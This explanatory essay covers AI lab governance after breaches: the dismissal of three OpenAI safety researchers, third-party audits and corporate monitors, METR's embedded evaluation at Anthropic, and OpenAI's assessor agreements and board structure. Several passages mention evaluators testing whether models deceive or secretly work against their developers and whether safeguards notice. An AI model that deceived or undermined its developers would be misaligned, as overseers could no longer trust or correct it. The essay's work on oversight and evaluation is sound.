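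The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their explanations differ:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it.
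- **Balesni** was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. By his account, OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- **Wang** says that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

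They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's newest models to the press. Their larger complaint was about the effect on their former colleagues. They argued that if OpenAI could suddenly dismiss people for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, the remaining staff would have to guess what was allowed and would become afraid to speak. This chilling effect can occur even if the company did not intend it.

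Both sides have reasons to defend their own accounts. The researchers want to protect their reputations, and OpenAI faces serious criticism if it dismissed people for helping an evaluator it had invited. OpenAI could reasonably withhold some details to protect former staff's privacy, though that reason is weaker now that the three have discussed the allegations in public. Privacy also does not prevent the company from publishing the information policy that was in force at the time.

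### Confidentiality and whistleblower law

OpenAI's 2024 release would not have protected the three, because it freed former employees from a ban on criticism, and the three were current employees accused by the company of mishandling information. A confidentiality duty covers facts whether or not they embarrass the company. Someone free of a non-disparagement clause can say that a lab's leaders are reckless, but could still be sued for publishing the design of its next model. Trade-secret law can forbid such a disclosure even without a contract.

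Labs need some confidentiality. A description of how a lab secures its models could help someone steal them, and *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that some of the disputed information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. But a lab can also label evidence of its own misconduct confidential. The law deals with this mainly by allowing people to take such evidence to certain recipients.

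California's Labor Code protects employees who report suspected law-breaking to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it. Since January 2026, the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, has also protected staff whose job is to manage the gravest safety risks. The law protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or a suitable person inside the company, even if nobody has broken another law.

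METR is a safety organisation outside both government and OpenAI. Congressman Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations. Bullock, whom Nolan quotes, thought the law probably should not protect such disclosures, though he reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

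Whistleblower law may also be the wrong test. The three researchers say they were doing work OpenAI had asked for, and don't claim to have exposed wrongdoing against its wishes. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a good reason, so OpenAI might have acted lawfully even if the researchers' account is entirely true. A lawful dismissal can still discourage other employees from answering an evaluator's questions.

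### Did the breach recur?

In 2024 OpenAI used the threat of losing valuable equity to control what people told outsiders. The case for calling this a recurrence is that, if the researchers are right, OpenAI did the same in 2026 with the threat of losing their jobs. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) treats the dismissals as part of a pattern in which OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. The timing supports this view. Less than three weeks earlier, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Koch and his co-authors support AI whistleblowers and are campaigning for outside oversight, but their chronology does not depend on their opinions.

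In OpenAI's favour, no evidence has emerged that it went back to the original breach, a secret contract that silenced people after they left. Korbak, Wang and Balesni criticised the company by name within about a week of losing their jobs, which under the old terms could have cost them all their vested equity. In their letter, they also say that until the dismissals, staff could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. Coming from people OpenAI had just fired, this is good evidence that conditions had been better than in early 2024. And if the three did break clear rules on sensitive information, dismissing them was not a governance breach.

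The second argument is stronger on the present evidence, so an outsider should not yet record a recurrence. The 2024 remedy was designed to let people speak after leaving, and it seems to have done that. It was not designed to protect employees who share information while still at the company, and it is still unclear whether OpenAI retaliated against three such employees.

The question would be easier to answer with the written rules that applied when the researchers shared the information, records of how OpenAI treated other staff who did similar things, and the findings of its investigation. A regulator may be able to demand all of these. A job candidate can instead ask OpenAI's current safety staff what they may now tell an outside evaluator without permission, and whether they have that answer in writing.

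## Independent audits and monitors

Former employees who are free to criticise a lab still cannot publish its secrets, but after a breach the lab can give an outsider access to them. An auditor examines a set period or system and then writes a report. A monitor stays for months or years and checks whether the organisation carries out its reforms. Embedded assessors at AI labs combine parts of both roles.

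Companies call nearly all of these auditors and monitors independent. Their independence depends on at least six terms of the agreement they work under, and an outsider can often check each term separately.

| Part of independence | Weak terms | Stronger terms |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and pay | The lab picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire | A regulator assigns the auditor and pays from a common fund |
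| Access | Documents that the lab selects | Systems, records and staff that the auditor selects |
| Scope | Whether the lab followed its own procedures | Whether those procedures could have stopped the breach |
| Control of the report | The lab can veto, edit or delay it | The lab can remove only certain secrets, and the auditor can disclose that it did |
| Length of stay | One visit on a date known in advance | Long enough to see the reforms in ordinary use, with later visits |
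| Bad findings | The lab receives advice | Someone with power over the lab receives the full report |

Strong terms in one row don't make up for weak terms in another. For example, an auditor who has read everything is of little use to outsiders if the lab can veto the report.

### A trial that changed the auditors' terms

The best evidence that such terms matter comes from a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

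The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new scheme. They also assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and engineers re-measured a random sample of the readings to check whether the auditors had reported honestly. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new scheme were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were also more honest under the new one, so incentives explain the difference better than character does.

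These figures give a rough estimate of how much a clean report revealed about a plant's compliance, assuming auditors never accused a compliant plant. Before the audit, a plant had a 41% chance of complying with the limit. Under the old system, a clean report raised that chance only to about 44%, because auditors passed nearly every plant. Under the new scheme, a clean report would have raised it to about 80%.

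The plants then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. The trial therefore measured changes in conduct as well as improvements in reports, which few studies of remediation do.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The package also depended on pollution that a second engineer could measure again and on a regulator with the power to close a plant. Nobody can re-measure a lab's decision to ignore a warning. But the problem with paid auditors under the old system also applies to labs. A lab that commissions its own audit after a breach chooses its auditor, as the Gujarat plants did, and the auditor has the same reason to please it.

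### Facebook's privacy assessments

A regulator's order does not guarantee a thorough audit. In 2011, Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had misled users about privacy. The final order, issued in 2012, required it to run a privacy programme and undergo an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the work.

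PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that they were working well enough to give reasonable assurance. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook had learned from a newspaper report that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The public learned in 2018 that up to 87 million users were affected.

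PwC could have missed this without being dishonest, because it was assessing controls that Facebook had designed and could rely heavily on what Facebook's managers told it. A company can follow its written procedures for approving apps even if those procedures let developers take far too much data. The lawyer Megan Gray argued in 2018 that assessments under FTC orders fell well short of what most people understand by an audit.

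The FTC rewrote the terms in 2019. Assessors had to gather and test evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on managers' assertions. The FTC could remove an assessor as well as approve one, and the assessor had to report every quarter to a privacy committee of the board. In 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found several gaps in the privacy programme, serious enough to put the public at substantial risk. One case isn't enough to establish that the new terms caused the harsher findings, since the programme had changed too, but such findings are what one would expect if the earlier assessments had been too easy to pass.

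### Corporate monitors

American prosecutors often settle with a company instead of taking it to trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they put charges on hold while the company meets set conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges. Some of these agreements require the company to pay for a corporate monitor, an outsider, often a former prosecutor, who investigates the failure and recommends changes.

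Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, studied 193 such agreements between the Department of Justice and listed companies from 2001 to 2019, a third of which required a monitor. They counted later violations of every kind, from bribery to pollution, and compared how the counts changed at companies with and without monitors.

Gallo and colleagues found that companies with a monitor committed 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was on site. That is 8 to 12 fewer for the average company, which committed 46 over the whole period studied. After the monitor left, violations rose back to their level before the agreement.

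Prosecutors do not assign monitors at random. They were less likely to require one if a company had disclosed its own wrongdoing or had more independent directors, and more likely to if the offence was severe. The researchers dealt with this in several ways:

- They matched companies on their characteristics, including governance, and on the compliance duties in their agreements.
- They matched agreements on their wording, because two companies with the same written duties may differ only in whether a monitor enforces them.
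- They matched companies on a score for integrity, which a computer model derived from transcripts of calls with investors.

The result held each time. Before the agreements, violations at the two groups of companies did not differ significantly. Successive administrations also favoured monitors to different degrees, so some companies were not given one for reasons unrelated to their conduct. This evidence is weaker than the random assignment in Gujarat, but an undetected difference between the companies could explain the result only if it appeared when the monitor arrived and vanished when the monitor left.

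Gallo and colleagues checked whether regulators had gone easier on companies that already had a monitor, and found no reduction in environmental inspections. A monitor may uncover violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, in which case the real improvement was larger than the measured one.

The researchers think monitors work by changing what managers treat as normal. Executives showed more concern for ethics and compliance in unscripted answers to investors while the monitor was in place, but this also faded after the monitor left. This is weaker evidence than the count of violations, because executives who know they are being watched may just talk more about compliance. Changes in these norms lasted longer where the monitor had done similar work before or stayed longer.

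Monitors cost companies about 2% of their net income. Monitored companies also became less innovative, judging by their patents, and stayed so after the monitor left. Gallo and colleagues suggest that the cost may explain why managers relax once the monitor leaves. The cost would matter a lot to an AI lab racing its rivals.

The earlier example of a monitor who prevents half of a lab's breaches looks optimistic, since the study found a fall of a quarter at most. Even that benefits the public while it lasts. But when a monitor is about to leave, the company's record before the breach is probably a better guide to its future conduct than its record under supervision. Outsiders can rarely consult the monitor's own view, because concerns about trade secrets keep most monitors' reports from the public.

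### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun this work. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai's *Anthropic Gives Six at METR Employee-Like Access* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the six could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team and that Anthropic had no veto over what they published.

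METR had worked under tighter terms until then. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days of access to the model and relied mostly on information that Anthropic supplied. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. In another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither.

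METR published the results of the deeper access in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company from 12 August, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's staff still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

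METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

Heavy redaction can be a sign of deep access, because an evaluator who sees more will find more that the lab wants to keep secret. Under the old terms, Anthropic had a veto and removed nothing, but the reviewers had read only a Risk Report. An outsider who judged the terms by counting redactions would miss this difference and prefer the old ones. Heavy redaction still leaves readers relying on METR's judgement where they would like to examine the evidence themselves.

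METR's access revealed a discrepancy that outsiders could not have found. In an August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic's own analysts were.

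METR had publicly criticized Anthropic before. In May 2026 it wrote that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of a model automating research. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a no. METR agreed that the danger was very low, but only because of other evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that accountants must meet.

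The complaint about money is the easiest to answer. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, only access and free use of the models. This removes the fee that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but METR still has reason to want to be invited back, because there are few AI labs to evaluate. The May and November reports suggest that this has not silenced METR so far. The complaint about authority is stronger. A bank cannot make its supervisors leave, and it can face penalties for ignoring them. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and METR's main sanction is to publish.

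### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. It had signed agreements with four organisations. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack in August. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire examines their internal workings.

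The published terms for Apollo and Transluce are detailed enough to set beside METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and pay | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no fee | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce, which takes no fee, and approves each person it sends |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, with limits | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, some internal tests and many past transcripts |
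| Scope of the first work | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Control of the report | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI may request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
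| Length of stay | Eleven weeks for the first assessment; Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

The other two agreements are harder to fit into the table. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well be valuable, but an outsider shouldn't count it as an audit.

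The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter a great deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that Transluce staff will examine at least one internal-only model, but the public will read only about models OpenAI has released.

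Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to it. This is better than reporting only to the managers whose work is under review. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so it is a poor safeguard when the board is at fault for a breach.

Apollo's use of what employees tell it is also restricted. If someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

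A list of approved contacts has some value because an engineer on it at least knows that talking to Apollo is allowed. Tomek Korbak, by contrast, says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR. But the people most likely to describe a manager's misconduct may not want to be on the list, and they are unlikely to come forward if OpenAI will hear about it first.

### Altman's pledge and the White House Accord

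On 12 September 2026, after Amodei's pledge, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Many safety researchers did not think the November agreements kept that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and welcomed the programme, but wrote that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

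OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, its lead for this work, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. These points are reasonable in themselves. A company still dealing with the consequences of a security incident may want to test its arrangements before giving outsiders unrestricted access to its systems.

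Yet Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements and has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. On this evidence, OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. It is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, because it calls the agreements a first phase. The assessment planned for early 2027 will be a fair test. If Transluce can then choose which systems to examine and whom to interview, the pilot will have been a step towards meeting the pledge.

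OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic has also signed the accord and describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept that commitment, but sees its failure to mention Altman's stronger commitment as a retreat.

The accord's pledge, as Anthropic summarises it, is so general that a lab could satisfy it with almost any of the arrangements in the table, and perhaps with the ten-day evaluation of September. When a lab has made two promises on the same subject, outsiders should hold it to the more specific one. Altman's promise was specific enough to test, because outsiders can find out what an ordinary employee may see.

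### The case for redaction

Labs have serious reasons to keep some findings secret. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Its answer is to show evaluators a great deal and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic gave METR a narrower reason for the November redactions: to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a strong reason, because METR was studying how much AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI. If its report had explained how Anthropic doubled its pace, other labs could have copied the method, and the audit would have increased the danger METR was measuring.

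Keeping a method secret may protect the public, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers of a redacted report can't tell which reason led to a redaction. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

A regulator bound to secrecy could read the full report and judge whether each redaction was necessary. Labs could also set an end date for redactions, since current figures on computing power will be of little use to a rival in two years. Neither step would require a lab to publish anything that is dangerous to release now.

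Delays in publishing assessors' findings need their own limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, would give labs time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that early would not endanger a fix. A fixed maximum number of days would prevent a lab from using security weaknesses as an excuse to hold back findings about its managers.

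### Proposals for tougher audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a common scale for auditing AI developers. It defines such auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes these audits.

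The scale's four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The level of audit that outsiders should want after a breach depends on what went wrong. If a lab skipped a test because its staff misread a schedule, an auditor can reasonably start from the records the lab hands over. If its leaders concealed something, their honesty is in doubt, so the audit should not rely on their cooperation. The auditor needs to draw records directly from the lab's systems, choose whom to interview, and compare the answers with documents that managers did not select.

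OpenAI's pilots seem closer to the bottom of this scale than the top. OpenAI decides what further access Transluce gets, so a lab determined to hide something could refuse the request that mattered. But Transluce has committed to reporting publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so outsiders would at least know which questions a refusal had left unanswered.

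## Changing leaders, boards and incentives

An auditor can report that a lab's leaders ignored a warning, but usually can't stop them from ignoring the next one. Preventing that may take a structural change, which alters who makes decisions, what they gain or lose by them, or who can overrule them. For example, a lab might replace its chief executive, stop paying bonuses for early releases, or give a committee a veto over releases.

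Renaming a team or adding a committee that can only advise doesn't change a lab's leaders, board or incentives. A head of product who released a model against the safety team's advice could ignore the committee's advice just as easily.

### Structures that leave practice untouched

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that, to gain legitimacy, organisations often adopt the formal structures outsiders expect but keep them separate from their daily work, which changes little.

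James Westphal and Edward Zajac tested this idea on executive pay in the 1990s. Many large American companies announced plans to tie their chief executive's pay to long-term results, but a substantial number then made little or no use of them. This was more common at companies with powerful chief executives. Investors welcomed the announcements even when the company never used the plan.

After a breach, outsiders should look for signs that someone has used the lab's new incentives and oversight powers. Evidence of reform is stronger once an executive has lost a safety bonus or a veto has delayed a product. An unused veto may still work, because managers may drop a risky plan when they expect the committee to reject it. But outsiders can't tell whether this is happening or the committee is idle unless the lab discloses which plans changed.

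The same test applies when a safety team disappears. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over the group that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, but the company maintained that the team still existed. OpenAI had earlier dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. The chair of its safety committee testified that other teams were doing some of their research (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Even if that is true, there may still be a gap, so outsiders should check whether the people who now assess the risks can delay a release, and whether they report to someone who wants it to go ahead.

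### What happens after companies replace leaders and directors

Most of the evidence comes from accounting scandals. Companies that have seriously misstated their profits have to publish corrected accounts, called restatements, so researchers can identify and follow these companies.

Farber (2005), in *Restoring trust after fraud*, compared 87 American companies that had fraudulently manipulated their accounts with similar companies that had not. In the year before detection, the fraudulent companies had fewer outside directors, and their audit committees met less often. Three years after detection, they had caught up on outside directors, and their audit committees met more often than those of the other companies. Companies that improved their governance had better share prices, but analysts and large investors did not return in greater numbers. These market reactions show what investors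 thought of the reforms, but not whether the companies committed fraud again.

CFA Institute's *Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud* summarises a similar study of companies that faced charges of fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001. These companies also added outside directors, and their later share prices and operating performance were comparable to those of companies that had not been accused. The researchers took this as a sign that better controls repair a reputation, but a company can perform well and still offend again.

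Gomulya and Boeker (2014), in *How firms respond to financial restatement*, found that companies with more severe restatements tended to choose new chief executives who had run a company or led a turnaround before, or who had a more elite education. Investors, analysts and the press reacted better to such appointments. Gomulya and Boeker argue that these qualities signal how serious the company is about restoring its reputation. They are weaker evidence of how the new chief executive will behave, since an elite degree doesn't show that someone will refuse to approve false accounts.

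Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015) found in *Of Scapegoats and Signals* that appointing an outsider after financial wrongdoing brought a gain of 3.85% with investors. Investors reacted worst when the company named an interim chief or no successor. Companies could also manage investors' reactions by scapegoating the old leader.

Companies badly need investors' approval. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) describes research on how strongly share prices respond to unexpected profits, a rough measure of whether investors believe the accounts. After a material restatement, the response fell by 56% and recovered gradually over about three years. Directors may also have personal motives. *Reassessing board member allegiance* (Gomulya and Boeker, 2016) suggests that directors the chief executive appointed may be especially worried about their reputations after deceptive accounting.

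An unreformed company has many of the same reasons to dismiss its chief executive as a reformed one. Suppose, for illustration, that 50% of reformed companies and 40% of unreformed ones dismiss theirs. An outsider who was 30% confident that a company had reformed should then be only about 35% confident after the dismissal.

In *Can Management Turnover Restore the Financial Statement Credibility of Restating Firms?*, Dao, Huang and colleagues (2014) measured repeat restatements. Their sample contained 1,485 yearly records from companies that filed restatements in 2004 and 2005. Companies that replaced their chief executive or chief financial officer were more likely to restate again than companies that kept both.

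Boards may be quicker to dismiss leaders when the underlying problems are worst, which could produce this pattern even if the new leaders did some good. Dao and colleagues traced the repeat restatements mainly to the new management and found more aggressive accounting under it, so the new managers were probably not just looking harder for old errors. They suggest that new leaders face high expectations, and that other urgent problems distract them from fixing the accounts.

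A restatement can correct an honest mistake, so a second one doesn't prove misconduct. Even so, none of these studies found fewer repeats after a company changed its leaders or directors. The best evidence of a fall in violations still comes from the study of corporate monitors by Gallo and colleagues, in which the benefit ended when the monitor left.

### When prosecutors should impose reforms

Prosecutors can use deferred and non-prosecution agreements to require structural changes, such as adding particular people to a company's board or changing who reports to whom. In *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, Arlen and Kahan argue that prosecutors do this too often.

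In their view, the threat of a fine is usually enough, because it gives a company reason to detect and report its own crimes. The threat fails when the managers in charge of detection gain personally from tolerating crime or from weak controls. The company would pay the fine, while the managers keep the promotion or the bonus. Only then should prosecutors intervene in how the company runs itself, and their reforms should do one of two things:

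- impose precise duties on named people who can expect to answer for breaking them, or
- move control over detection to people who don't share the managers' motives, such as outside directors or a monitor.

Arlen and Kahan would generally not impose reforms on a company whose top managers promptly investigated the wrongdoing, reported it and cooperated, because they see such conduct as a sign that the weak controls were an oversight. They would also generally not impose reforms where a controlling shareholder has the power and the incentive to keep managers acting in the company's interest. This second exception suits AI labs poorly, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on the public. A controlling owner who profits from an early release may, like the managers, want to skip a safety test.

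This argument for reform rests on economic reasoning and doesn't show that companies that adopt such reforms reoffend less. But it gives outsiders a good way to match a reform to a breach. For example, if executives skipped a safety test because their pay depended on the launch date, someone else should control the release.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so it did not need shareholders' consent. Within days nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. Besides their loyalty, they had money at stake, since investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted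 to remove him left the board.

Two of those directors later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Helen Toner said that a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", led to the dismissal. She also said that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. In a deposition described by Sarkari Forms, Tasha McCauley accused Altman of fostering a culture of lying and of being dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model.

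If Altman misled the directors who were supposed to oversee him, that was a governance breach. Musk sought Altman's removal in his lawsuit, but the trial did not settle whether Altman had misled them. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI on a question of timing and never considered the underlying claims.

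OpenAI had already commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the company published only a summary. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, and said it did not result from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) notes that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

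Outsiders don't know what WilmerHale's lawyers concluded about Altman's honesty. The finding that his conduct didn't require removal doesn't rule out serious deception, because a board can have good reason to dismiss an executive even when it isn't obliged to. The new directors, who decided to keep Altman, also controlled how much of the evidence anyone else could read.

The crisis changed OpenAI's structure, though not in the way the old board had intended. Most of the directors who had tried to remove the chief executive left, and he kept his job. Their successors had the same formal power to dismiss him but had seen that using it might cause the company to collapse. A power to delay one model is easier to use, because staff and investors have much less to lose from a delay.

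### A committee that can halt releases

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Roth reports in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that Altman led it alongside two other directors and that it was to make recommendations. A committee with those terms could not have stopped Altman from releasing a model. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it power to delay releases. The Verge reported that Altman was no longer a member. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

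Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. He added that the committee's requests for more data had delayed other releases, and that the company had not pushed back.

This is fairly strong evidence that the committee is more than a formality, because Kolter was under oath and described specific uses of its authority. It would be stronger if outsiders knew which models he meant and how long the delays lasted. A company may accept a week's delay to a minor model but resist one that would cost it a large contract. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 isn't clearly another example, since Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns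 among the company's researchers.

### The 2025 restructuring terms

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed this in court, but they agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions on how its nonprofit would control the new company.

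The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) made the safety committee's powers more secure. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even when a model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all board meetings. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

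Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. In 2024 OpenAI could have withdrawn the committee's powers at any time. Now it must at least notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and removing the committee's power to halt releases would breach the agreement. Because the attorneys general had leverage over the restructuring, the terms are better evidence of the limits on OpenAI than of its leaders' intentions.

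| Body | Could it halt a release? | Has it done so? | Who could remove its members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board, November 2023 | Yes, since it controlled the whole company | No known case; it dismissed the chief executive instead | Formally, the directors themselves; in practice, pressure from staff and investors forced most of them out |
| Safety committee, May 2024 | No, it could only recommend | No | The nonprofit board, which included Altman |
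| Safety committee since September 2024 | Yes | Two formal requests for delay, according to its chair | The California terms don't specify; normally the nonprofit board |
| Company board since October 2025 | Yes, through its authority over managers | No known case | The nonprofit, or two-thirds of shareholders within a yearly limit |
| Attorneys general | Only through a court | No | Voters |

Control over who sits on the company's board is the weakest part of OpenAI's arrangement. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported Delaware's announcement that the nonprofit alone could appoint and remove the company's directors. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) found that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders could use this power to remove a director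 they considered too cautious, although they can't choose the replacement.

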